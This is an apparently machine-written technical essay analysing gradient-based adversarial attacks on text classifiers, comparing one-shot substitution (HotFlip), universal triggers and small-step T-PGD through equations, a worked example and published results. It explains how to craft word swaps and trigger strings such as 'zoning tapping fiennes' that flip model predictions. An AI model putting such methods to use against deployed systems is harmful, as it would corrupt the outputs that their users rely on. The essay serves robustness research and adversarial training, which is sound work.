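# Small-step perturbation and one-shot gradient word substitution in text attacks: when a linear estimate of the loss can be trusted

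## How a gradient predicts the effect of changing a word

An adversarial attack on a text model is a small, deliberate edit that makes the model give a wrong answer. The target is usually a classifier, such as a program that labels film reviews positive or negative or sorts news stories by subject. The attacker swaps a word or two so that the classifier changes its label, even though a human reader would not. Researchers build these attacks to find out how fragile a model is and to make extra training examples for hardening it. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes white-box attackers, who have the model's parameters and gradients, from black-box attackers, who can only submit inputs and look at the outputs. A black-box attacker can still get gradients from a proxy model, which is the attacker's own substitute for the hidden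 model.

Text is awkward to attack because words are discrete. An attacker can brighten a pixel by half a percent, but no word lies half a percent of the way from "good" to "terrific". There are two main ways around this. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) uses one gradient to rank every possible replacement at once. *Bridge the Gap Between CV and NLP!* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) changes the numerical representation of the words continuously and only afterwards converts it back to real words. The dispute is about whether a gradient, which describes the loss right at the current word, still describes it at the distance of a replacement word.

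### The first-order estimate

A model's input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (2025) gives a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens for retrieval models built on BERT, a language model from Google. Each token has an embedding, a vector of typically several hundred numbers, stored as one row of the embedding matrix. The first layer of the model replaces each token with its row, and the rest of the model does arithmetic on vectors.

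The loss is a number that measures how badly the model does on the correct label. For a classifier, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to that label, which is about 0.11 if the probability is 0.9 and about 2.30 if it is 0.1. An attacker tries to increase the loss. The gradient g at one token's embedding is a vector with one entry for each coordinate of the embedding, giving the rate at which the loss changes as that coordinate increases. One backward pass through the network computes this gradient for every token in the text.

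Call the current token's embedding e_old, the candidate's e_new, and the difference between them d. If the loss L is smooth, its Taylor expansion around the current embedding is

L(e_old + d) = L(e_old) + g · d + ½ dᵀHd + higher terms

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Keep only the term with the gradient in it and the predicted change in loss from the swap is

first-order estimate = g · (e_new − e_old)

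The linear estimate covers every single-token swap with one forward pass, one backward pass and a set of dot products. Computing the exact losses would take a separate run of the model for each swap, which comes to 20 × 30,521 = 610,420 runs for a sentence of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 30,522. Recent papers still use the formula. *CamoDocs* (2026) derives it to choose tokens for poisoned documents, and *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) applies it outside attacks, to estimate how much each token contributes to a reward model's score.

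At a single position, e_old is the same for every candidate, so an attacker can drop it and rank by g · e_new alone. *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (2020) uses this shortcut. The shortcut fails when the attacker compares swaps at different positions, because g and e_old both differ between positions.

Some authors write the same estimate with one-hot vectors. A one-hot vector is as long as the vocabulary and has a 1 in the token's place and zeros everywhere else. Multiplying it by the embedding matrix picks out the token's row, an identity that *Traveling Salesman-Based Token Ordering Improves Stability in Homomorphically Encrypted Language Models* (2025) writes out for quite different purposes. By the chain rule, the derivative of the loss with respect to the one-hot entry for token j is g · e_j. So for a swap from token a to token b,

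∂L/∂x_b − ∂L/∂x_a = g · e_b − g · e_a = g · (e_b − e_a)

*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, a survey by Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), uses the form on the left-hand side. It equals the embedding version, so the rankings are the same. However, the one-hot notation hides differences in the length of swaps. Any two different one-hot vectors are exactly √2 apart, but some swaps are much longer than others in embedding space.

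### Why distance matters

The linearisation error is the true change in loss minus the first-order estimate. Write the swap as d = t·u, where t is its length and u is a direction of length 1. The leading part of the error is then

½ dᵀHd = ½ t² (uᵀHu)

Doubling the distance in a fixed direction doubles the estimate but quadruples this part of the error. Balda, Behboodi and Mathar (2018), in *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms*, state that the linear expansion leaves out terms of the order of the squared length of the perturbation. If the curvature between the two embeddings never exceeds M in size, the error is at most ½Mt². This is only an upper bound. If the loss is flat or linear in direction u, the estimate can be accurate even for a long jump, and over long distances the higher-order terms can add to the second-order error or cancel some of it.

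Work on images measures this gap in several ways. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, look for its largest absolute value within a given radius. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) divides the gap by the true loss and averages over the data, which gives a relative error.

Distance also gets into the ranking itself. A dot product is a product of lengths and a cosine:

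g · d = ‖g‖ × ‖d‖ × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the gradient and the swap. At one position ‖g‖ is the same for every candidate, so the ranking depends on length times cosine. Take a token at distance 4 with a cosine of 0.3, which means it lies mostly off to the side of the gradient. It scores 1.2‖g‖. A token at distance 1 with a cosine of 0.9 scores only 0.9‖g‖, so the distant token wins, and the ceiling on its error is sixteen times as high. One-shot substitution, which replaces a token with whatever a single gradient ranks best, therefore leans towards exactly those candidates for which the estimate is least trustworthy. How much this hurts in a real model depends on how widely the distances between embeddings vary. If all tokens are about equally far apart, the cosine decides.

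Taking smaller steps reduces the bound on the linear estimate's error. Suppose the attacker covers the same distance t in N equal steps and computes a fresh gradient at the start of each one. The error in each step is at most ½M(t/N)², so the total error is at most ½Mt²/N, which for ten steps is a tenth of the single-step bound.

Evidence from images suggests that the loss is less linear in the directions attackers use than in random ones. Qin and colleagues build on an earlier observation that the loss curves most sharply along the gradient. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examines networks made of linear pieces joined at kinks and finds significantly more non-linearity along the direction of a gradient attack than along a random one. Testing linearity in random directions could therefore overstate how accurate the linear estimate is in the directions an attacker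 uses. Qin and colleagues also found that training makes a large difference to linearity within a small radius. None of these measurements involves word embeddings, so for text I would treat them only as a reason to check the estimate.

Using the same gradient to change several words adds another source of error. The linear estimate adds up the effects of each swap, but the true loss also depends on how the swaps interact. For swaps d₁ and d₂ at two positions, the second-order term includes a cross term d₁ᵀH₁₂d₂ that no single-word estimate contains. Madsen and colleagues give the double negative as a combination that a greedy search would miss because it makes one change at a time.

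### A worked example

Take a model with embeddings of only two numbers and a loss of

L(x, y) = 2x + y − x²

The current word is a = (0, 0), where the loss is 0. The vocabulary has two other words, b = (3, 0) and c = (1, 1). The gradient of this loss is (2 − 2x, 1), which equals (2, 1) at a.

The first-order estimate is 2×3 + 1×0 = 6 for b and 2×1 + 1×1 = 3 for c, so one-shot substitution picks b. But the true loss at b is 6 + 0 − 9 = −3, so the attack makes the classifier more confident in the right answer. The true loss at c is 2 + 1 − 1 = 2. The linearisation errors are −9 for b and −1 for c. In this example, they come entirely from the second-order term, because the loss has no higher-order terms.

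The score is highest for b because its distance is 3, compared with 1.41 for c. In the product, this outweighs b's slightly lower cosine with the gradient, which is 0.89 compared with 0.95 for c.

The loss does rise at first in the direction of b. The true change along that line is 2t − t², which rises to 1 at t = 1, returns to zero at t = 2, and is negative after that. Three steps of length 1 along the line, each with a fresh gradient, give estimates of 2, 0 and −2. These sum to 0, while the true change is −3, so the error shrinks from −9 with a single gradient to −3. More usefully for the attacker, the second gradient already shows that going further in that direction gains nothing.

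The vector now moves in steps of length 0.5, each in the direction of the current gradient instead of toward a particular word.

| Step | Position | Loss there | Nearest word |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | (0, 0) | 0 | a |
| 1 | (0.45, 0.22) | 0.92 | a |
| 2 | (0.82, 0.56) | 1.53 | c |
| 3 | (0.99, 1.03) | 2.03 | c |

As x grows, the first coordinate of the gradient shrinks, and the vector's path bends away from b and towards c. Decoding, which turns a perturbed vector back into a token, gives c from the second step on.

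After the first step, the nearest word is still *a*. An attack that decoded after every step and continued from the decoded word's embedding would return to (0, 0), compute the same gradient and repeat the same step forever. It keeps the 0.5 of progress only if it continues from the perturbed vector instead.

The example makes small steps look better than they are, because I put c right next to the path. If c weren't in the vocabulary, the vector at (0.99, 1.03) would decode to a, and there would be no attack. The loss at a perturbed vector is also not the loss of any text. As the steps continue, y keeps growing, and after ten steps the vector is near (1.00, 4.53) with a loss of about 5.5, but the nearest word is still c, whose loss is still 2. Small steps reduce the linearisation error along the path but introduce a decoding error at the end. Instead of choosing the nearest word, *Unsupervised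 Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* trains a separate network to recover tokens from perturbed vectors. With either method, an attacker has good reason to limit how far the vector moves.

### One step and many steps on images

Attacks on images went through the same development first. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It computes one gradient and shifts every pixel by the same small amount ε in the direction that raises the loss, giving x + ε·sign(∇L). They argued that this works because networks behave linearly enough for thousands of tiny shifts to add up to a large change in the output. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.25, one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered handwritten digits. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) made the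 method iterative in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*. Each step moves every pixel by one brightness level out of 255, clips the result to keep each pixel within ε of its original value, and then recomputes the gradient. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated this as projected gradient descent (PGD), which, despite its name, here takes repeated gradient steps that raise the loss and returns to the permitted region after each one. They also restarted it from many random points inside that region.

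The steps in the worked example divide the gradient by its length instead of taking its sign. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) lists this variant as the "Fast Gradient L2" method. Balda and colleagues show that both methods find the best step on a linearised loss, but measure the size of the step differently.

Goodfellow and colleagues point out that FGSM is exact for logistic regression, a model that passes one weighted sum of the inputs through a fixed curve. The loss of such a model is curved, so a linear estimate gets the size of each change wrong. But the loss always rises or always falls with the weighted sum, so a single gradient ranks the candidates correctly at any distance. The same would be true of word swaps in a model that simple, and an attacker needs only the ranking to be correct. In a deep network, nothing guarantees even the ranking.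 In image experiments, Mądry and colleagues found that as the permitted perturbation size grew, the perturbations found by PGD matched the direction of the original gradient less and less, and some pointed against it.

Kurakin and colleagues compared one-step and iterated gradient attacks on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Below ε = 48, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, the iterated method fooled the classifier more often. Above that, it stopped improving. The one-step method reduced accuracy to almost zero at ε = 128, but by then its noise had also made the images unrecognisable to people.

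An image attacker can choose ε, and every point inside the permitted region is a valid image. A text attacker who must end on a real word is limited to the distances fixed by the embedding matrix, and even the shortest may be too long for the linear estimate to be accurate. The success of FGSM at small ε is therefore weak evidence that the estimate works for a full jump, a move from one token's embedding straight to another's.

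### Four choices that "iterative" blurs

Attacks of both kinds are commonly called "iterative", a word that covers at least four separate decisions: how many gradients the attack computes, how far it moves on each gradient, whether it keeps the perturbed vector between steps (the retained state), and whether it runs the model on candidate texts to get their true loss (the forward check). Each of these decisions changes the outcome in the worked example.

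| Procedure | Gradients | Step length | Between steps | Forward checks | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot substitution | 1 | full jump | nothing to keep | none | b, loss −3 |
| One-shot ranking, then a check of b and c | 1 | full jump | nothing to keep | 2 | c, loss 2 |
| Repeated full jumps | 10 | full jump | starts from the new word | none | back at a, loss 0 |
| Small steps with a reset | 10 | 0.5 | returns to the nearest word | none | a, loss 0 |
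| Small steps with retained state | 3 | 0.5 | keeps the vector | none | c, loss 2 |

The repeated full jumps are the best argument against counting gradients. After the first jump the attack is at b, where the gradient is (−4, 1). The estimate is 12 for a return to a and 9 for a move to c, so the attack jumps back to a, and then to b again. It never visits c, even though it recomputes the gradient every time, because each jump is too long for the linear estimate to be accurate.

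The attack needs small steps as well as retained state. If it takes one step of length 3 instead of several of length 0.5, it lands near (2.68, 1.34), where the loss has dropped to about −0.49 and the nearest word is b.

The forward check takes less compute than the small steps. It finds c with one gradient and two extra runs of the model. By a common rule of thumb, a backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the checked version takes roughly the compute of five forward passes and the three small steps take that of nine. *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* uses this method. Its appendix notes that the linear approximation "may be loose", so the attack computes the actual loss for the 50 best-ranked tokens at each position. However, the check can only find a word that the gradient has shortlisted. This isn't a problem with a vocabulary of three, but with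 30,522 tokens, a good nearby word could rank below 50 distant ones with inflated estimates, and the attack would never test it.

This makes comparisons between published attacks hard to interpret. An attack that takes many short steps, keeps its state and checks its candidates may beat one that uses a single gradient and checks nothing, but the improvement could come from any of those differences. To show that it comes from the small steps, an experiment has to use the same number of gradients, the same handling of state and the same checking in both attacks, or at least give both the same number of model runs.

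### How to score an attack

The main measure is the attack success rate (ASR), usually the share of attacked texts whose prediction changes, but definitions vary. In one experiment, Ebrahimi and colleagues count a success only when the classifier gives the wrong label with at least a set level of confidence. For one of their image attacks, Qin and colleagues count only the cases in which the classifier outputs a particular wrong label chosen in advance. For their other image attacks, they report adversarial accuracy, which is accuracy on the test set after the attack. If the attacker targets every text that the model originally classified correctly, adversarial accuracy equals clean accuracy times (1 − ASR). For example, a model with 90% clean accuracy has 18% adversarial accuracy under an attack with an 80% success rate.

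An attack can easily reach a high success rate by badly damaging the text, as FGSM did to its images at ε = 128, so papers also measure sentence quality. One measure is USE similarity, which compares the original and altered sentences using the Universal Sentence Encoder, a Google model that turns a whole sentence into one vector. The score is usually the cosine between the two vectors, and a value near 1 should mean that the altered sentence has kept its meaning. Versions of the encoder differ, so it matters which one a paper used; *T-PGD*, the code release of Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), calls for version 4. A high score doesn't guarantee that the meaning is the same. Ebrahimi and colleagues give the example of "this was a good movie", where replacing "good" with "bad" reverses the sentiment. The two sentences share a topic and four of their five words, so an encoder may well score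 them as similar. A classifier that changes its label after that swap is correct, but the attack would count the change as a success.

Perplexity measures how unexpected a language model finds a text. For a text of N tokens it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token | the tokens before it) )

A perplexity of 50 means that the language model's average uncertainty at each token was equivalent to choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. Dividing by N corrects for length, because a long text has a lower total probability than a short one however well written it is. Madsen and colleagues raise the same problem for paraphrase scores. Authors treat lower perplexity as a sign of more fluent text. The value depends on the language model and how it splits text into tokens, so figures from different scorers aren't comparable. Perplexity is also calculated without reference to the original sentence,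 so "this was a bad movie" counts as fluent whatever the original said.

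## HotFlip and the attacks that followed it

Ebrahimi and colleagues built HotFlip mainly for classifiers that read text one character at a time, so a token in most of their experiments is a single character. The basic edit is a flip, which replaces one character with another. They represent the text as a sequence of one-hot vectors. They represent a flip from a to b as a vector of the same total size, with −1 in the entry for a, +1 in the entry for b and zeros elsewhere. Adding this vector to the original text's representation gives exactly that of the edited text.

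HotFlip scores the flip by the directional derivative of the loss along this vector. This derivative equals the gradient's entry for b minus its entry for a, which is the first-order estimate in one-hot form.

HotFlip also treats an insertion or deletion as several flips. Turning "past" into "pas!t" takes two flips, changing the fourth character from t to an exclamation mark and the fifth from padding to t. The attack adds up the estimates for the flips and divides the sum by the length of the combined vector, which is √(2N) for N flips. Without the division, an insertion near the start of a long word could score highly just because it shifts many letters. The sum ignores any interaction between the flips, which is a strong assumption for neighbouring letters in one word.

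### Many gradients, but only full jumps

One flip is often not enough, so HotFlip searches for a sequence of them. A greedy search applies the best flip, recomputes the gradient on the new text and repeats. A beam search does the same but keeps the b most promising texts at each stage instead of one. For three changes c₁, c₂ and c₃, the score of the sequence is

∂J(x₀)/∂c₁ + ∂J(x₁)/∂c₂ + ∂J(x₂)/∂c₃

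where J is the loss, x₀ is the original text, x₁ is the text after the first change and x₂ is the text after the first two. With a budget of r flips, the search needs on the order of b × r forward passes and as many backward passes. Testing every flip exactly would take on the order of b × r × L × |V| forward passes, for a text of L characters and an alphabet of |V|. Suppose the text has 200 characters, the alphabet has 70, the beam holds 10 texts and the budget is 20 flips. HotFlip then needs roughly 200 passes in each direction, and the exact search needs about 2.8 million.

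In this form, HotFlip computes a fresh gradient after every flip, so it isn't a one-gradient attack. But each flip still goes all the way from one character to another, and the linear estimate has to be accurate over that whole distance, as in the repeated full jump of the worked example. The score also never corrects its estimate for c₁, even though the forward pass at x₁ gives the true loss there, so an inflated first estimate stays in the total to the end.

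The method still worked very well on characters. Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a classifier trained on AG's News, which contains news stories in four subject classes. They used a beam size of 10, let the attack change up to 10% of the characters and allowed a change only if it produced a word outside the vocabulary, so "mood" could become "mooP" but not "moon". That edit changed the classifier's label for a story about Soweto from World, with 57% confidence, to Science/Technology, with 95% confidence. Even when a success required 90% confidence in the wrong label, the beam search fooled the classifier on more than 90% of the texts. At a threshold of 50%, it changed an average of 4.18% of the characters. The changes had little effect on human readers. The median accuracy of crowd workers fell from 87.49% on clean texts to 85.71% on altered ones.

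The gradient deserves some credit for HotFlip's success, because HotFlip did much better than a greedy attacker that queried the model with random character changes. But Ebrahimi and colleagues don't compare the estimated changes in loss with the true ones, and an attack with ten parallel searches and a generous budget can succeed despite many bad estimates. Some of the success also comes from the beam search, because the greedy version of HotFlip, which also recomputes its gradients, did worse, particularly at high confidence.

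The same paper also uses a truly one-shot version of HotFlip. Ebrahimi and colleagues needed examples quickly for adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from attacked texts, so they ran one backward pass and applied the top-ranked flips all at once, changing 20% of the characters. Training on these texts reduced the success rate of the full beam-search attack from 98.16% to 69.32%. Training on random character changes reduced it only to 95.63%, and training with a limited amount of noise on the character embeddings reduced it to 87.43%. So examples from a single gradient can be useful even when a fifth of the characters change at once. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute the remaining vulnerability mainly to the test-time attacker being strictly stronger than the one used in training. The test-time attacker both recomputes its gradients and keeps a beam, so we can't tell from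 this experiment which of the two makes it stronger.

### Forty-one successes on words

Replacing whole words was much harder than replacing characters. Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a convolutional network that classifies sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, using the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST). To preserve meaning, they required the old and new words to be the same part of speech and their embeddings to have a cosine similarity above 0.8. They also didn't allow the attack to replace stop words such as "the" or to swap a word for another form of itself. With one or two flips under these rules, the attack produced 41 successful examples, or 2% of the test sentences that the model had originally classified correctly. Some of these replaced a positive word in a negative review with an even more positive one, such as changing a "good" name for a film to a "terrific"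 one.

The rules, rather than a failure of the linear estimate, probably explain most of the 2% success rate. They leave few candidates for each word, and they also shorten the jumps. If two embeddings have the same length ℓ and a cosine of 0.8, the distance between them is √(2 − 1.6) × ℓ, or about 0.63ℓ, compared with 1.41ℓ for unrelated words with a cosine of 0. The bound on the second-order error is therefore at most a fifth of what it would be for unrelated words. The estimate should be most reliable here, yet the attack almost always failed. An exact search over the same few candidates would have shown whether better swaps existed, but the paper doesn't report one.

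### Did the later attacks search only once?

Yuan and colleagues later objected that several gradient attacks search only once, and that this search can go beyond the range where the loss is close to linear. Of the three works they cited, the objection fits one well and another poorly. The published summary of the third is too vague to tell whether the objection applies.

*Robust Neural Machine Translation with Doubly Adversarial Inputs* (Cheng, Jiang and Macherey, 2019) uses one-shot gradient word substitution to train translation models to handle small changes in their input. During training, its procedure, AdvGen, computes the gradient of the translation loss at each chosen word of the source sentence. A separate language model proposes the ten words most likely to fit the context at that position, and AdvGen picks the one whose embedding, minus the original word's, has the highest cosine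 similarity with the gradient. In most of the experiments, AdvGen replaces a quarter of the source words, chosen at random. It makes all the replacements in parallel, without recomputing the gradient between them or running a forward pass to check the loss.

AdvGen then runs a second time, on the words fed to the decoder, the part of the model that produces the translation. For this run, it computes a new gradient using the altered source sentence. The procedure therefore uses two gradients, one for each sentence it edits. Each edit replaces a word directly with another real word, so there are no altered vectors to convert back into words afterwards.

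Cheng and colleagues avoid one weakness of the usual ranking, because a cosine doesn't grow with distance as a dot product does. In the worked example, ranking by cosine would have picked c, the right word, from one gradient. But the cosine doesn't shrink with distance either, so a distant word in a slightly better direction would still rank above a close one. The language model keeps the candidates plausible in context, but it doesn't guarantee that their embeddings are close to the original word's.

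The complaint that such a search is less effective is harder to test against this paper, because Cheng and colleagues weren't trying to break a fixed model. They measured translation quality in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with human translations. On their Chinese–English validation set, BLEU rose from 44.59 to 46.95. Most of the gain came from changes other than the altered source sentences. With the language-model training already in place, adding only the altered source sentences raised the score from 45.08 to 45.23, while adding only the altered decoder inputs raised it to 46.26. Training with gradient-based noise on the embeddings, which they tested for comparison, reached only 45.11. None of these figures is an attack success rate, and a stronger attack wouldn't necessarily make better training data.

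### A step, then the nearest word

The charge doesn't fit Behjati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, in *Universal Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*. They look for a short string of words that fools a classifier when an attacker inserts it into any text at all. The search begins with random words. For each text in the data and each word in the string, it does the following:

1. It inserts the current string into the text and computes the gradient of the loss at the word's embedding.
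2. It adds α times that gradient to the embedding, with α = 1.
3. It finds the real word whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the result, and puts that word into the string.

The attack then moves on to the next word or text, and goes through the data repeatedly. With 1,000 texts and a string of five words, one pass takes 5,000 gradients, so this is far from a one-off search.

It isn't a small-step attack with retained state either, because after the third step the search discards the perturbed vector and continues from the embedding of a real word. If the nearest word is the one already in place, the progress is lost; otherwise the word changes, and the net move is a full jump. This kind of reset trapped the attack in the worked example, but the attack by Behjati and colleagues is partly protected because each new text gives a different gradient. They describe a learning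 rate of 1 as appropriate for moving between the word vectors of their vocabulary, which suggests that they chose an α large enough for words to change.

The attack targeted three recurrent networks, which read a text word by word, on AG's News, which has four classes. The table gives the percentage of texts the networks classified correctly when adversarial words were inserted at the beginning.

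| Words inserted | LSTM | LSTM with averaged outputs | Bidirectional LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.42 | 92.80 | 93.23 |
| 1 | 49.72 | 87.92 | 89.07 |
| 3 | 25.35 | 25.23 | 28.53 |
| 5 | 25.84 | 25.00 | 25.01 |

Random guessing would give 25% accuracy. The single word "abandonware" halved the first network's accuracy. Five random words lowered accuracy by only about five percentage points, so the gradient clearly helped to find damaging words. But a string like "three-station, succumbs, supercookies, cypherpunk, virtualisation" at the start of a news story is easy to notice, and the attack has no term that favours fluent text.

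The last target of the criticism is *TextTricker* (Xu and Du, 2020), which presents two versions of an attack on text classifiers. One alters words according to the change in loss. If that means the true loss after each candidate edit, this version doesn't use the linear estimate and the criticism doesn't apply. The other computes "expected gradients" in the embedding space and uses them to restrict the edits to a certain direction. In work on explaining models, that term usually means an average of gradients taken at several points, but TextTricker's abstract doesn't define it. The abstract also doesn't give the length of the move or explain how the attack gets back to a word. *Step by Step Loss Goes Very Far* (Gaiński and Bałazy, 2023) lists TextTricker alongside HotFlip among the methods that use gradients to guide a heuristic search. That description fits both a one-off search and a repeated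 one, so it remains unclear whether the criticism applies to TextTricker.

### Universal triggers and a direct comparison

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) tried both approaches, and their paper, *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, provides the most useful evidence from this period. Like Behjati and colleagues, they searched for an all-purpose string, which they call a trigger. The search starts from a filler such as "the the the" and averages the gradient over a batch of texts. It uses the first-order estimate to rank every word in the vocabulary for each position in the trigger. Then, working from left to right, it runs the model with the top candidates at each position and keeps the ones with the best true loss on the batch. For sentiment analysis they used 20 candidates and a beam of one, so a three-word trigger takes about 60 forward runs over the batch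 for each round of gradients. The procedure then repeats with the new trigger.

On SST, putting "zoning tapping fiennes" in front of positive reviews cut the model's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. On SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, a model has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first. For pairs where it does, adding the word "nobody" to the second sentence made one model label 99.43% of them as contradictions. The same search worked on reading-comprehension models and on OpenAI's language model GPT-2.

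These results all came from full jumps, but they did not depend on the linear ranking alone. Wallace and colleagues report that checking several candidates at each position "greatly improves results" over checking fewer. If the top-ranked word were usually the best one, extra candidates would add little. The gradient therefore seems good at producing a shortlist but much worse at picking the best word from it. A wider beam helped a lot on reading comprehension but little or not at all on classification.

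How the candidates are shortlisted also matters. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) includes a control for this, two attacks that used no gradient but still chose their final trigger from 256 candidates. They had quite limited success on SST and on the contradiction pairs of SNLI, and gradient-based attacks did significantly better. The paper's main method aims for more natural wording, and its triggers were slightly less damaging than those of Wallace and colleagues.

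Wallace and colleagues also tested a small-step alternative, which they describe as similar to the method of Behjati and colleagues. They moved each trigger token's embedding a short distance α along the negative gradient to lower the loss for a target label, then took the nearest real token by Euclidean distance. They report that the linear ranking, which makes the full jump between tokens, "converges faster", and they used it in all their experiments. This result counts against any general preference for small steps.

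A little algebra shows how closely related the two procedures are. For an attacker who wants to raise the loss, the nearest token to e_old + αg is the one that minimises ‖d − αg‖², where d is again the difference between the new and old embeddings. Expanding the square and dropping what is the same for every token, this is the token with the highest value of

g · d − ‖d‖² / (2α)

The first term is the first-order estimate, and the second penalizes distance. Increasing α weakens the penalty, so the choice approaches that of the linear ranking. If α is small enough, every other token scores below the old token's score of zero, and the attack makes no substitution.

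In the worked example, b scores 6 − 4.5/α and c scores 3 − 1/α. If α is below 1/3, the word stays at a. Between 1/3 and about 1.17, the attack correctly picks c. Above 1.17, it picks b, the same mistake that one-shot substitution makes. The penalty has the same form as the bound on the linearisation error, ½M‖d‖². If the attacker knew the maximum curvature M and set α to 1/M, the nearest token would have the best guaranteed change in loss. In practice nobody knows M, and it probably differs for every text.

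So a small step followed by an immediate return to a token is a cautious full jump, and we would expect it to converge slowly if α is too small. Wallace and colleagues give no value for α, no curves and no final success rates for this version, and they don't say whether it had the same forward checks. They found that different random starts ended at similar losses, so a slower method might eventually have reached an equally good trigger. Their result is a reason to doubt small steps that return to a token each time, but it doesn't test an attack that keeps the perturbed vector from one step to the next.

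Li, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Vulnerability of Natural Language Processing Models via Universal Adversarial Texts*, also describe the linear ranking as more efficient than the method of Behjati and colleagues, though they don't test the two against each other. They are concerned that the gradient from a single text may be unreliable, because a neural network's loss isn't usually smooth. They average the gradient over ten artificial points rather than taking smaller steps. One version adds slight random noise to the embeddings, and another spaces the points along a straight line from zero to the original embeddings. They then use the linear ranking as before.

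Averaging gradients for a single text sometimes matched the attack of Wallace and colleagues, which used batches of texts. Against a recurrent network on SST without pretrained embeddings, the noise version and the batch attack both succeeded 53% of the time. Against a convolutional network on Yelp reviews, also without pretrained embeddings, the batch attack succeeded every time and both averaged versions failed completely. Li and colleagues don't report a control that uses a single text and a single unaveraged gradient, so it's unclear whether the averaging helped.

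## T-PGD: how it moves a sentence in small steps

Yuan and colleagues first posted their attack in October 2021 and published it in 2023 as Textual Projected Gradient Descent, or T-PGD. They argue that a method that picks a substitute word from one gradient may have to take a large step to reach that word, and the loss may not stay close to linear over that distance. T-PGD instead changes the embeddings slightly, recomputes the gradient and changes them again, until the changes add up to a different word.

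A diagram in the paper shows the idea with three words. The original word is a, and the first gradient step leads to a point t₁ that still decodes as a. A one-shot search extends that direction and picks b. The small-step search continues to t₂ and t₃, and its path bends towards c, the better substitute. The diagram is hypothetical, like the worked example, which shows much the same situation. Yuan and colleagues don't measure the linearisation error of any real word swap.

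The explanation of the diagram also seems to contain a slip, where it says that one-off methods choose b because cos(at₁, ab) is smaller than cos(at₁, ac). A smaller cosine means a poorer match with the gradient step, so a search by cosine would choose c. The inequality makes sense if it compares angles. If b lies 20° off the step and c lies 35° off, the cosines are 0.94 and 0.82, so b is the closer match. The June 2023 preprint has the same inequality. Even with the inequality corrected, the explanation describes a ranking by direction alone, like that of Cheng and colleagues. HotFlip's ranking also depends on distance, and with these angles it would place c first if c were at least 15% farther from a than b is.

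### The algorithm, step by step

T-PGD uses two models. The proxy model is a BERT classifier that the attacker has fine-tuned on local data, and it supplies all the gradients. The victim returns only a label. The proxy's layers up to layer m turn the embeddings e into hidden states h, one vector per token, and the remaining layers turn h into a prediction. The attack on a sentence x with correct label y then runs as follows:

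1. Replace one random token of x with BERT's placeholder for a missing word.
2. Start an empty list of candidate texts and set the best similarity so far to 0.
3. Look up the embeddings e₀ and draw a small random perturbation δ₀.
4. Add the latest perturbation to the embeddings: eᵢ = eᵢ₋₁ + δᵢ₋₁.
5. Run the proxy up to layer m and decode the hidden states into a candidate text.
6. Compute the USE similarity between the candidate and x.
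7. If the candidate is new and its similarity beats the best so far, record both and send the candidate to the victim.
8. If the victim gives a wrong label, the similarity is above a fixed threshold and no word has become its antonym, return the candidate and stop.
9. Otherwise, compute the proxy's loss and its gradient g at the perturbed embeddings, update the perturbation to δᵢ = Proj(δᵢ₋₁ + α·g/‖g‖), and go back to step 4.

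After a maximum number of passes through steps 4 to 9, the attack returns to step 3 and starts again with new noise.

The random mask is meant to widen the search. The decoder has to fill the gap from context, so the word in that position can change before the first gradient step. In the published order of steps, masking happens only once, so every restart has the same gap and differs only in its noise.

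The amount of noise is unclear because Yuan and colleagues draw each entry uniformly between −ε and ε and divide by N, which they don't define. *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) divides similar noise by √N. It uses PGD on word embeddings to train language models, without turning the vectors back into text. A sentence of 20 tokens with 768 numbers each has 15,360 entries. If N is the number of entries, dividing by √N gives noise with a typical length of 0.58ε, while dividing by N gives about 0.005ε, which is almost none. If N is the number of tokens, dividing by N gives about 3.6ε, which is already outside the permitted region.

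Step 9 divides the gradient by its length, so each update has length α, however steep the loss is. The gradient's length here is its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries for all tokens, so α is the length of the update to the whole sentence. If 20 tokens share an update equally, each moves 0.22α, but if the gradient is concentrated on one token, that token moves by nearly α. Zhu and colleagues point out that this update assumes that the loss is locally linear.

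Each new gradient reflects the changes already made at every position, so it partly accounts for the interactions between words that a single gradient misses.

As Yuan and colleagues describe it, the similarity filter compares each candidate with the original sentence and allows a query only if the similarity is higher than any before it. If the first candidate fills the gap correctly and so reproduces the original, its similarity is 1, no later candidate can exceed that, and the attack never queries the victim again. Even if the first candidate differs from the original, each later query requires a higher similarity than any before it, although the text will tend to drift away from the original as the perturbation grows. Yet the attack averaged 211 queries per text against one victim, so the experiments may not have used exactly the published rule.

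T-PGD also has a simpler filter for antonyms, because opposites often appear in similar contexts and so have similar embeddings. The filter looks up the replaced words in WordNet, a database of word relations. It would reject a change from "good" to "bad", but only after using a query on it. It would miss a change from "this was a good movie" to "this was no good movie", because WordNet doesn't list "a" and "no" as opposites.

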